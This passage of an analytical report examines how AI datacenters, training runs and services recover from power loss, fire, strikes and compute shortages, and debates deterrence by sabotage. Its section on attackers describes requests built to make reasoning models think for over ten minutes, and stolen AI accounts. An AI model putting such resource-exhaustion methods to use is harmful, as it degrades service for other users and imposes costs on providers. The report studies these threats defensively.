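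On-site power changes this exposure but doesn't remove it. A site with its own gas plant can keep running through a grid failure, and the plant is usually behind the same fence as the servers. But the plant needs a steady supply of gas, often from a pipeline that crosses open country. A site with both a gas plant and a grid connection is safer than one with either alone, if each can carry enough of the load. The AI sites that opened without standby generators are the most exposed.

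A datacenter that lost its outside fiber-optic connections could continue a training run on its own chips, but could not answer customers' requests. Seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen allied with Iran, renewed their threats there in March. Damage to these cables would affect inference across regions far more than training at a single site.

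For the owner, the most important difference between an attack on the power line and one on the building is whether the servers survive. Cutting the power line usually leaves them intact, and they can restart when power returns. A fire in the building may also destroy the servers, which cost more than the rest of the site. However, a power attack can affect more sites at once. If the July 2026 line failure in Northern Virginia had been part of a larger attack lasting weeks, many datacenters would have needed fuel deliveries at the same time.

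## What happens to AI services and training runs when capacity is lost?

When a datacenter goes down, its AI services can move to any other site that has a copy of the model and enough spare chips. A training run can also resume elsewhere from a checkpoint, but it usually needs one large cluster, which is much harder to find at short notice. The harm therefore depends on how long the repair takes and how much spare capacity the company has.

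### How one missing part prolongs an outage

Recovery time runs from the start of an outage until the company restores or replaces the lost capacity. Crews can replace several parts at once, so recovery time depends mainly on which damaged part without a spare takes longest to replace. Suppose a fire destroys cooling pipes that take a month to replace, servers that take six months, and a large power transformer that takes two years. Everything that depends on the transformer will be down for two years. Spare servers wouldn't shorten the outage, but a spare transformer would cut it to about six months.

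Availability over a long period is

working time ÷ (working time + repair time).

If a site that normally works 99.9% of the time has one six-month outage in ten years, its availability over the decade drops to about 95%. That outage causes as much downtime as 500 years of ordinary faults. If the operator had a spare and finished the repair in two weeks, availability would be about 99.5%. A spare for the part that takes longest to replace could prevent months of downtime, compared with the few hours a year that better maintenance might avoid.

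A service can recover long before its building does, as long as its data exist somewhere else. Careem moved its systems to another region overnight, while Amazon still hadn't fully restored its Gulf regions six months later. Data held only in Bahrain are permanently lost, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026), even though customers had about a month between the first zone's failure and the second's to move them. A company that lost its only copy of a model in a building fire would not have that warning.

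### Moving inference to another site

Copying a finished model is usually easy. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, and a company can do this long before anything goes wrong. To run the model at another site, the company also needs software that works on the chips there, and customers may need their stored data there too. AI companies have some reason to limit the number of copies, since each one gives thieves another chance to steal the model.

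Spare chips are the harder requirement. Suppose a company has 100 units of inference capacity and customers use 90. The shortfall after an outage is demand minus the remaining capacity:

| What the company loses | Capacity left | Demand | Demand it can't serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal sites | 90 | 90 | None |
| Two of ten equal sites | 80 | 90 | 10 units (11%) |
| One large site with 40 units | 60 | 90 | 30 units (33%) |

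The company has 10 spare units in every case, but they only cover the loss of a small site. Losing one of the ten sites uses up the whole reserve, so the next fault will cause a shortage.

Amazon's customers in the Gulf could move because the rest of its network had room for them. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a total of 2 GW for all datacenters in the six Gulf Cooperation Council states, and the damaged sites were only part of that total. Colossus 2 alone has more than 1.2 GW of IT power, so its users would be much harder to move elsewhere if it were lost.

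AI companies have recently had little spare capacity even without losing a site. In early 2026, demand for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew faster than the supply of compute. The service that connects developers' products to Anthropic's Claude models was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to April 8, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. That is about 23 hours of downtime, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% availability that established cloud providers typically achieve. The Decoder links the outages to the compute shortage, though some may have had other causes, such as software errors.

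The software company Retool switched to OpenAI because of these outages, although its founder preferred Anthropic's model. A single customer can switch this way, but if a large provider lost a major site and all its customers switched at once, its rivals would run short of computing capacity too.

A company can also serve more customers with its remaining capacity by using smaller models. In the example above, after losing the 40-unit site, the company could keep half of the demand (45 units) on its best model and move the rest to a model that needs a third as much compute (15 units). The total would equal the 60 units that remain, so every customer would still get an answer, though half would get a worse one. Switching only helps customers whose tasks the smaller model can do.

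### What a training run loses when a machine fails

All the GPUs in an ordinary training run work in step, so one failed GPU can stop the whole run. Engineers or software then have to find and replace the faulty machine, reconnect the GPUs and load the last checkpoint, and the GPUs have to repeat the work done since then. If failures come at random, each one loses, on average, half the work done between two checkpoints.

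Saving checkpoints more often reduces the lost work but takes time itself. A standard formula gives the best interval as

√(2 × time to save a checkpoint × average time between failures).

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the software company Lablup, applies this to a real cluster that trained a 102-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs. Saving a checkpoint took about 18 seconds, and the run stopped abnormally about every 56 hours, so the best interval between checkpoints was 45 minutes. The actual interval was over two hours for most of the training. Lost work and saving together took up 2.2% of the training time, compared with about 1.3% at the best interval, so even a poorly chosen interval wasted little time at this scale.

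The run lost an average of 59 minutes of work at each abnormal stop, and loading the checkpoint and data took another 33 minutes. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when software restarted the run automatically and 3.3 hours when staff did it. But only four of the 12 series of automatic attempts succeeded, partly because the cluster had just three spare servers and operators were often using them to replace suspect machines.

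When a training run goes wrong, finding the fault can take longer than restarting. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers three months of training jobs across the company. When a machine reported an error, engineers typically found the source in 2 to 15 minutes. In one case a run hung, and the diagnosis took more than an hour and a half. Finding a GPU that was producing wrong results without reporting an error took over eight hours of testing. ByteDance now often removes a whole group of suspect machines instead of searching for the faulty one, and keeps tested spares ready. It can also save a checkpoint after every training step, which slows the run by less than 0.9%.

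Larger runs fail more often because they have more parts, and they take longer to restart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's experience, estimates that a run on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes and needs 10 minutes to recover. That leaves 8 minutes of useful work between failures, or 44% of the time.

Meta's solution is to divide the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model. The groups train on different data and regularly combine their results. When a GPU fails, only its group stops. Once repaired, the group copies the current model from the others before it rejoins. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3.

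The 44% figure may exaggerate the problem. Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, a 100,000-GPU run with eight GPUs per server would stop about every 50 minutes. Even if each restart took 10 minutes, about 80% of the run's time would be useful. The newest clusters may well fail more often, but operators can fix recurring faults, as Meta did with its GPUs.

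| Run | Type of evidence | Share of time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 9,600 GPUs (Wan and colleagues) | Three-month production run | Up to 97% |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | Production runs | 95 to 97% |
| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs, all stopping together | Estimate from measured restarts | 44% |
| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs, in separate groups | Estimate from measured restarts | 80% |

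Restarts are getting faster. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which reconnecting 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds, while Meta has cut this step to about 200 seconds for 98,000 GPUs. *PHOENIX* (2026) brings in a replacement machine without restarting the whole job. It resumed a small model's training on 64 servers in about 30 seconds, compared with 150 seconds for an ordinary restart, which also requires repeating the work done since the last checkpoint. One of the two simulated failures came 82 minutes after the last checkpoint, so repeating that work would have accounted for most of the lost time.

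### What a training run loses when the whole site fails

These methods depend on most of the cluster surviving. ByteDance can restart quickly because it keeps backup copies of the checkpoint on other machines in the same run, so it doesn't have to fetch them from remote storage. Those copies protect the run when a machine fails, but a fire that destroyed the cluster would destroy them too, so the company also needs a recent checkpoint at another site.

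Checkpoints are larger than finished models because they also hold the information needed to continue training. Each one in Lablup's cluster was about 1.3 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit link could send off-site in 17 minutes. Meta's engineers mention a model with 2 trillion parameters, whose checkpoints would each be about 25 terabytes if checkpoint size grows in proportion to parameter count. Sending one over a 100-gigabit link would take roughly 35 minutes. A company could therefore send a checkpoint off-site every few hours and lose only a few hours of training if the datacenter failed.

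The longer delay comes from finding another cluster. Wan and colleagues note that at tens of thousands of GPUs there aren't enough spare machines to replace a whole run's hardware. If training speed is proportional to the size of the cluster, then

delay = lost work + wait for a cluster + remaining training time × (old size ÷ new size − 1).

Suppose a 90-day run loses its site on day 60, and the last off-site checkpoint is two hours old:

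| What happens next | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| An equally large cluster is free after a week | 7 days |
| A cluster half as large is free after a week | 37 days |
| The company waits six months for repairs | 6 months |
| The run was spread over eight equal sites and continues on seven | 4 days |

The two lost hours hardly matter in any of these cases. Without an off-site checkpoint, the company would have to repeat all 60 days of training as well.

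A large AI company could probably get a second cluster by stopping other work. OpenAI used more compute for experiments than for final training runs in 2024, so pausing experiments could free many chips. But those chips may be spread over several sites, while an ordinary training run needs them close together. Engineers would also have to divide the checkpoint among a different number of GPUs, and ByteDance lists errors in this step among the causes of hung jobs. Renting a second cluster instead is difficult when compute is scarce.

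The last row of the table depends on methods that are still unproven at full scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, divides a training run among groups of chips that send updates to a central program, which doesn't wait for groups that are late or have failed. The groups exchange about a hundredth as much data as in ordinary training, so they can be far apart. Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year. With eight groups, 88% of the computing capacity did useful work, compared with 58% for an ordinary run that could continue on fewer chips after a failure. The resulting models performed about equally well.

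Google's largest test model had 9 billion parameters, less than half a percent of the 2 trillion that Meta mentions. The test also simulated many short failures but not the permanent loss of a site. The design should handle such a loss if the central program runs somewhere else or has a backup. Meta's method offers less protection. Its groups can occupy different buildings, but the buildings are close together, so one failed substation or grid connection could stop them all.

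### Who gets cut first?

A company that can't buy enough compute has to choose whom to serve. No major AI provider has had to do this after losing a large site, but shortages caused by rising demand give some idea of whom providers would probably serve first.

OpenAI published its priorities in August 2025, after the launch of GPT-5 brought more demand than it could handle. According to The Stack, chief executive Sam Altman put paying ChatGPT users first, existing commitments to software developers second, improvements to the free service third, and new demand from developers last. Businesses that had not yet secured capacity therefore ranked below free users. The list concerns growth, though, and a company that had to withdraw service might choose differently.

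The shortage of early 2026 mostly affected casual users and people on flat-rate plans. PYMNTS's *AI Usage Limits Are Becoming the New Reality for Consumers* reports that providers introduced daily caps, weekly limits and automatic switches to weaker models. Anthropic restricted use at peak hours and temporarily doubled its limits at other times, which lets the same chips serve more people. OpenAI shut down its video app, Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business products.

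Large businesses with long contracts are better protected when capacity is lost. A start-up that rents chips by the hour would probably lose access long before a bank with a reserved cluster. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. The hourly price of Nvidia's Blackwell chips on the open market rose by 48% in two months, to $4.08. These increases came without any large AI site going down, so a sudden loss of capacity could raise prices further.

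Research capacity is the largest reserve an AI company controls. Suppose the company in the earlier example also has 100 units for research. After losing 40 units of inference capacity, it could move 30 units from research and serve every customer. Its research capacity would fall by 30%, but customers wouldn't notice until its next model was late. A company in close competition might prefer to limit service to its customers instead. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in 2026 that the company was making "very tough trades" about projects it could not pursue, which suggests that it does cut internal work.

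Safety research may be especially likely to lose compute because it brings in little revenue and doesn't directly speed up the next model. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". This is one former employee's account, and it doesn't show how a company would act after an attack. Some safety work is also hard to postpone, such as testing a model before release or monitoring it for misuse. If a company cut that work but kept serving customers, its systems would become less safe while it was under pressure.

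Public services have no automatic priority on a commercial provider's computers. After the Daejeon fire, the South Korean government could restore its most important systems first because it ran all of them. A cloud company has to honor its contracts, and it may not know which customer runs a hospital's scheduling system. Amazon suspended billing in its UAE region after the strikes in the Gulf, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026), but suspending billing doesn't give customers anywhere else to run their systems. How well a public service copes will depend mostly on whether it arranged backups and reserved capacity beforehand.

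### What scarcity does for attackers

Compute is worth more to thieves when it is scarce. At the prices above, renting 100 Blackwell chips for a weekend cost about $13,000 before the two-month rise and nearly $20,000 after it. A thief who gets into a company's cloud account can use that capacity or sell it, and the company gets the bill. Sysdig, a cloud security company, found sellers offering stolen AI access through Telegram and Discord for PayPal and cryptocurrency payments. When legitimate buyers face waiting lists, a stolen account also provides capacity that is hard to buy.

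Other attackers want to run up the victim's costs. This was the most common way of causing harm among the attacks on AI systems that the security company CrowdStrike observed, according to Business Standard (2026). Both companies sell protection, and their findings cover only what they could see. But the motive is plausible, since AI services charge by use and a stolen account can cost its owner a lot even if it holds no secrets. During a shortage, the owner may also reach its usage limit and be unable to buy more.

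Attackers can also overload an AI service without stealing anything. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the longer they write, the more compute they use. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these models sometimes reason at great length even about simple sums. Requests can be designed to make them reason for much longer. In tests reported in *ReasoningBomb* (2026), one request kept the public version of DeepSeek-R1 reasoning for more than ten minutes, and another for more than thirteen. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that its requests also affected OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, and warned that such attacks can slow the service for other users.

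The harm from long requests depends on how much spare capacity the provider has. A model can write a thousand words in about ten seconds, so a ten-minute request might use roughly 60 times as much compute as an ordinary one. The comparison is rough because a busy server also works more slowly. In the example with 90 units of demand and 100 of capacity, one such request for every 540 ordinary ones would use up the 10 spare units. After the provider loses the 40-unit site, it would have no spare units, and each long request would displace about 60 ordinary ones.

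These results come from researchers' demonstrations on models released in 2024 and early 2025, not from attacks that brought down a major provider. Providers can limit how long a model reasons, and *ReasoningBomb* suggests detecting requests that resemble known attacks. The caps that companies use to ration compute also help by limiting how much any one account can consume. An attacker then needs many accounts, which makes stolen ones even more valuable. Anthropic has already blocked outside tools that imitated its own software to get around subscription limits.

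## Would attacks on datacenters stop a country's AI development or only delay it?

Attacks on datacenters would probably delay a country's AI development by a few months to about three years. They could stop it only if they also ended the country's ability or willingness to build new sites. The delay depends more on how long the country goes without new chips and buildings than on how much compute the attacker destroys.

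A company that loses one site can often move its work to another. A government trying to hold back a rival would have to prevent such moves across a whole country, a far larger task than any attack on datacenters so far. One of the best-known proposals for keeping peace between AI powers assumes that governments could succeed.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states will deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because each could destroy the other in return.

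If only one state had superintelligence, it might develop weapons that could defeat even a nuclear-armed rival, and its rivals could not rely on a promise of restraint. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) are most concerned about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A lead of a few months could then grow very quickly.

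The threat works only if rivals can see the project, disrupt it, and do lasting damage. Hendrycks and Khoja say rivals can see it because frontier AI needs datacenters that are too large and too hot to put underground easily, and because most AI companies protect their secrets poorly. The means of disruption range from covert interference and cyberattacks to missile strikes as a last resort. The damage could last because the hardware costs billions of dollars and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to protect itself against all of this would fall behind its competitors.

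If these premises hold, a state that races ahead will lose its project, so states have little reason to race. Build times only partly support the last premise. A single large site takes years to replace, but a country with dozens of sites under construction keeps gaining new capacity.

Whether the damage lasts matters most for deterrence by denial, which works by convincing a rival that its attempt will fail. Deterrence by punishment works by convincing the rival that the consequences will be too severe. David Abecassis applies this distinction to MAIM in *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Threats against an AI project alone are mostly a form of denial, so they work poorly if the rival expects to rebuild in a year. Threats of wider attacks add punishment, but they also bring the two states closer to war.

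Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, doubt that even the threat of an effective attack would deter a state from continuing its AI program. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that a state that stops its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it might prefer to keep going and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even then, because the state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous research methods. This is a reasonable defense of making threats, but in offering it they concede that the threats may only slow the rival.

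### Can rivals see a dangerous project?

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state could enlarge its training runs a little at a time without ever giving its rivals a clear reason to attack. It might also spread a project over many sites or hide part of it.

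Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a usable red line and would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. For example, US generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be.

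Datacenters are fairly easy to find. Epoch AI has located almost half of the world's AI compute from public sources, and intelligence agencies can presumably find much of the rest. But satellite images don't show whether a datacenter is being used to serve customers or to automate AI research. Rivals would need spies or intercepted communications to find out, and states may become better at hiding how they use their datacenters. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses in AI.

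An unsigned reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article defends MAIM but accepts that poor visibility and doubts about whether an attack would work make it less stable than nuclear deterrence. The reply calls these problems manageable while security is weak and there are few frontier datacenters, but says states will eventually have to address them.

### Would a state carry out the threat?

Sabotage could lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If the United States expects China to make that choice, the threat of sabotage won't deter it. Governments also treat AI training as normal business and missile strikes on another country's companies as acts of war.

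Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as governments understand what is at stake, and they want states to begin with mild interference so that a rival can back down. Better security could remove that option. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects learn to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes remains, which would be dangerously unstable. The likely response to an attack is also unclear. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds a significant gap in US strategy on this point and recommends that the government commit to specific responses to attacks on AI infrastructure.

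*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to explain why the nuclear case is more stable. A nuclear first strike is worth launching only if the gain from success exceeds

(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of acting. Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. If the strike has a 50% chance of success, the gain must be worth at least 102. If the chance is 5%, the gain must be worth 1,920. Weapons that can survive a first strike keep π low, so neither side attacks.

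A race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, has no such safeguard, because the loser could not retaliate once the winner was dominant. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM does not rest on retaliation. A rival would have to act before the project succeeds, so the strength of the threat depends on how well the attack would work.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews this debate and estimates the odds of each step, with China as the attacker. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect a US superintelligence to leave China nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then attack, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25%.

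Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, but he counts the second step as true only if the attacks themselves cause a delay that long. By that definition, the chance of such a delay is at least 42% (0.7 × 0.6), and 25% is the chance that the United States also gives way. These are one researcher's judgments, and he treats the three steps as largely independent. Still, they separate two outcomes that people in this debate often confuse, since an attack could cause a long delay without persuading anyone to stop.

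### What a model of strikes found

Most of this debate took place without any estimate of how long an attack would delay AI development. In 2026, a researcher whom Delaney mentored built a quantitative model of this delay for the United States and China. It estimates how much later each country would reach set levels of effective compute (hardware times algorithmic efficiency), including one that corresponds to superintelligence.

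The model uses a published forecast for the growth of global compute and Epoch AI's data for the sizes of datacenters. In the model, China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14% today to 9% by the time of the attack, on the assumption that the United States will have closed some of China's routes to foreign chips. A separate model describes how quickly algorithms improve with the available compute. The researcher then removed different amounts of compute and compared the results with a future without attacks.

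| Level of attack | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, datacenters only | Destroys 50 to 90% of existing compute once | Little delay |
| Minimal, chip supply only | Stops most production of advanced chips | Almost ten times the peak delay, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Does both | A similar peak delay, but later attacks still work |
| Maximal | Does both and keeps destroying 90% of new compute | The longest delays |

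Overall, the researcher estimates that attacks would delay superintelligence by one to five years, with earlier attacks causing the longer delays. No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years.

An attack on chip supply becomes less effective as a developer installs more of the compute it needs to reach its goal. The best time to attack is therefore years before superintelligence, but that is when the evidence of danger is weakest and a government would find it hardest to justify a war.

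Even the smaller attacks would be very large operations. The researcher estimates that they would involve several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country, some of which have many separate buildings. By comparison, Iran's campaign in the Gulf damaged four sites.

### How planned construction makes up the loss

Destroying datacenters gains little time because planned additions can soon replace the lost compute. Suppose a country's compute grows 2.2-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI gave for the value of OpenAI's compute. In the first year, the country adds 120% of its original stock. If an attack at the start of the year destroys 90% of that stock but none of the planned additions, the country ends the year with 130% of the compute it had before the attack.

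If *g* is the annual growth factor and *f* the share destroyed, compute returns to its level before the attack after

log(1 + *f*) ÷ log(*g*) years.

Making up a 90% loss would take about 0.8 years at 2.2-fold growth a year, or a little over six months at 3.3-fold growth, an estimate for the world's stock of AI chips. The world would make up the loss of its five largest sites, roughly an eighth of its AI compute, in less than two months at 2.2-fold growth.

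The attack delays later goals even less. Without it, the country would have 4.84 times its original compute after two years. The attack delays reaching that level by less than three months, because the compute the country lost is small compared with what it has built since.

The delay is much longer if the additions also stop. If no new compute arrives for two years and growth then resumes on the original schedule, the country needs 2.8 years to recover what it lost and reaches the 4.84-fold level 2.2 years late. The stoppage accounts for two years of that delay, and the loss of existing compute accounts for the remaining few months.

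Attacks on chip supply therefore cause longer delays than attacks on datacenters. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post, estimates that losing Taiwan's chip production would cut the flow of new compute to US companies by a factor of 12 to 18. In the example above, annual additions would fall from 120% of the original stock to between 7% and 10%, so each year without normal supply would delay the country by almost a year. The estimate is rough, but it is similar to the figure in the strike model, where more than 90% of future compute is lost for years.

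A war could set back a country's AI development even if no attack were aimed at AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. A war there could hold back American AI for longer than strikes on American datacenters would.

### Buildings and power as well as chips

The 0.8-year figure assumes that each new chip has a finished building with power. This is reasonable for planned sites, because their owners have already ordered the equipment and arranged the electricity. The country doesn't have to repair any destroyed site to stay on schedule.

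But many planned additions are on campuses that already operate. Microsoft's Wisconsin site, for example, should grow about sixfold by 2028. An attack on the working buildings could also destroy the substation that the planned buildings need, or keep builders away. If the country lost half of its planned additions as well as 90% of its existing compute, it would need about 1.3 years to return to its starting level of compute.

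Repairs would also compete with new construction. To replace a destroyed transformer quickly, an operator would probably have to take one from another project. The country could recover faster than the original schedule only if it had extra chips, buildings and power at the same time.

The strike model's published description includes limits on chip production but no separate limit for buildings or power. The model therefore probably underestimates the delay from attacks on datacenters alone, though the original schedule allows for some of these limits. The omission matters less for attacks on chip supply, because builders could finish datacenters while the chip factories were out of action.

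The hardest part to replace also depends on the country. In the United States, it would often be a powered building, because most of the chip factories are abroad and would survive an attack on US soil. In China, it would be the chips. The Institute for Progress expects Chinese companies' compute to nearly double by 2027, with American-designed chips providing about 65% of the total. If that growth takes a year, adding compute at the same pace would replace a 90% loss in about a year. If a war ended the imports and Chinese-designed chips made up only 35% of the planned additions, replacement would take almost three years.

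China could not quickly make up the difference with domestic chips. The AI Futures Project's *why america wins* forecasts that China will make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States strictly enforces its export controls. This forecast isn't independent of the strike model, which uses the project's AI progress forecasts for its goals. But it agrees with the evidence that chips are already China's tighter limit.

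### Would anyone keep paying for new datacenters?

The strike model assumes that the country under attack keeps building as planned. Its author acknowledges that strikes would frighten private investors and insurers, and that the government might have to pay instead.

So far, investors have been less easily frightened than this suggests. AI construction in the Gulf has generally continued since the Iranian strikes. But investors might react very differently if an attacker had destroyed most of a country's datacenters and could do it again.

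After a single attack, the delay doesn't depend much on spending. If the country kept building at the rate it had reached on the day of the attack, and construction didn't speed up further, it would recover in 1.1 years instead of 0.8. A fall in orders would also take time to affect how much new capacity opens, because sites already under construction could still open over the next year or two.

After repeated attacks, spending can decide the outcome. Suppose the attacker destroys 90% of existing compute and then 90% of everything the country adds:

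| What happens after the attacker destroys 90% of existing compute | Time to return to the original level |
|---|---|
| All planned additions arrive | 0.8 years |
| Half the planned additions arrive | 1.3 years |
| No additions arrive for two years, then growth resumes | 2.8 years |
| The attacker destroys 90% of additions, and construction keeps growing 2.2-fold a year | 2.9 years |
| The attacker destroys 90% of additions, and construction stays at its original rate | 11 years |

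If the country builds more each year than the year before, it eventually reaches every goal, but 2.9 years late, because it always has a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had. Few investors would keep increasing construction if nine out of ten new buildings were likely to be destroyed, and even a government might give up. If construction stays constant, the delay is long enough to stop AI development for most practical purposes.

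A sustained campaign could therefore stop a country's AI development, although the model's results at first suggest otherwise. But the attacker would have to keep bombing a nuclear-armed rival for years.

### Would software keep improving?

Better algorithms can also make up for lost hardware. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a country left with a tenth of its compute and no new chips regains its original effective compute in about 2.1 years. If the chips it planned to add also arrive, it needs six months.

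However, if better thinking can't make up for missing experiments, a 90% loss of compute also slows the software progress expected to offset it. The strike model partly accounts for this, because the harm to research grows faster as the loss approaches 100%.

The uncertainty is greatest once AI can do all AI research by itself. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of a millionfold gain in effective compute during the first year after that, if the developer goes as fast as possible. At a steady rate, two months of that progress would offset the loss of 90% of the developer's compute. But the developer would have only a tenth of its hardware left, and if research slowed in proportion, recovery would take about 20 months.

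This range is a good reason not to rely heavily on the three-year maximum. In the strike model, even constant attacks can't prevent superintelligence, but that result depends on rapid software progress, and there is little evidence so far that progress is accelerating by itself. If progress remains ordinary, compute will matter for longer, and attacks on chip supply could delay superintelligence by more than three years. If software improves as quickly as Redwood Research expects, an attack after AI research is automated may delay it by only months.

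### Pooling the surviving compute

A government could also take over the surviving datacenters and give them to its leading AI company. Normally, that company has only part of the country's compute and uses some of it to serve customers. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* estimates that a fictional leading US company would have 2.5 times as much compute if it received its rivals' share, so it started with about 40% of the total.

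The strike model assumes that customers use 37% of the leading company's compute, so the company has 63% for research. After an attack, the government gives the company 90% of all surviving compute, and the company uses all of it for research. Combining these assumptions with the 40% share gives the following results:

| Share of the country's compute destroyed | Leader's research compute without pooling | With pooling |
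|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 357% |
| 50% | 50% | 179% |
| 72% | 28% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 36% |

An attack could speed up the project it was meant to stop if it persuades a reluctant government to take control and pool the country's compute. In the strike model, pooling almost cancels the delay from a medium attack, and after some attacks on chip supply, the leading company has more compute than it would have had in peacetime. With pooling, an attacker would have to destroy 72% of the country's compute before the leading company had less for research than it started with, or more than 80% if the company started with 25% of the country's compute.

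The table overstates how useful the pooled compute would be. The surviving chips would differ in type and location, so the leading company could use them more easily for experiments than for its largest training runs, and its engineers would need time to adapt their software. Other companies would lose their computers, and customers would lose services that parts of the economy may depend on by then.

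Pooling compute after an attack also helps less if a country has already pooled much of it. CSIS expects China to concentrate its compute even without an attack, in clusters of 100,000 GPUs or more, so that at least one Chinese company can compete with American ones. That would give China's leading developer more compute in peacetime but leave less for it to take over after an attack. It would also put more of the developer's capacity in a few places. In the United States, where several large companies compete, pooling could offset much more of the loss.

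### What the attacker would gain

China would have to destroy more sites than the United States would, and those sites would be much farther from its own territory, where its military is less able to fight. China also depends on American-designed chips, so attacking the supply of those chips would damage its own AI industry. If the United States responded in kind, China could end up further behind than it was before the attack.

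Even so, a delay of one or two years could be valuable to a state that expected to lose everything. That state might use the time to catch up, or researchers might use it to make AI systems safer. But a country that has just been attacked is unlikely to use the time carefully. The strike model's author expects such a country to put its AI projects under military control and develop the capabilities it needs to defend itself.

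The threat of an attack could hold back AI for longer than an attack would, if it led both sides to agree on limits. Delaney argues that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American AI, and that both sides would then want reliable ways to check compliance. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a temporary arrangement that would lead to this kind of verification. The threat could only have this effect if neither side had to carry it out. After an attack, the defender would have strong reasons to scatter and protect its new datacenters, so a second attack would gain less time than the first.

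## What would make AI capacity more resilient, and at what cost in speed?

Datacenter owners can guard against some of the longest outages cheaply, as long as the protection doesn't delay a site's opening. Spare parts and separate control networks cost little compared with leaving a site idle for six months. Keeping reserve capacity idle costs far more than these measures, as does anything that delays construction.

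*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates how much delays cost datacenter owners. In its financial model, a 100 MW US datacenter loses about $550 million of its lifetime value if it opens a year late, and about $178 million if it opens three months late. The paper warns that the model's trends are more reliable than any single figure. If losses scale with capacity, a three-month delay would cost the owner of a 1 GW site about $1.8 billion.

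A six-month outage at such a site wastes about $3 billion. A measure that delays the opening by three months is therefore worthwhile for the owner only if it has at least a roughly 60% chance of preventing such an outage, which few measures could achieve.

| Measure | Protects mainly against | Main cost for a 1 GW site | Time added before opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare transformers | Long waits for a replacement | Perhaps $100 million | None, if the spares arrive after the site's own units |
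| Standardized designs | Waits for custom parts | One design flaw can affect every site | Usually saves time |
| A second power supply | Loss of the grid connection or gas supply | About $5 billion for an on-site plant | None, if the site opens on the first supply |
| Physical protection | Intruders and small attacks | Roughly $120 million to $600 million | Little, if planned early |
| Separated control networks | Hackers who try to reach power and cooling controls | More staff and less convenient remote access | Little in a new building |
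| Reserve capacity | Loss of a whole site | About $8 billion a year per idle gigawatt | Slows growth, because the idle servers do no work |
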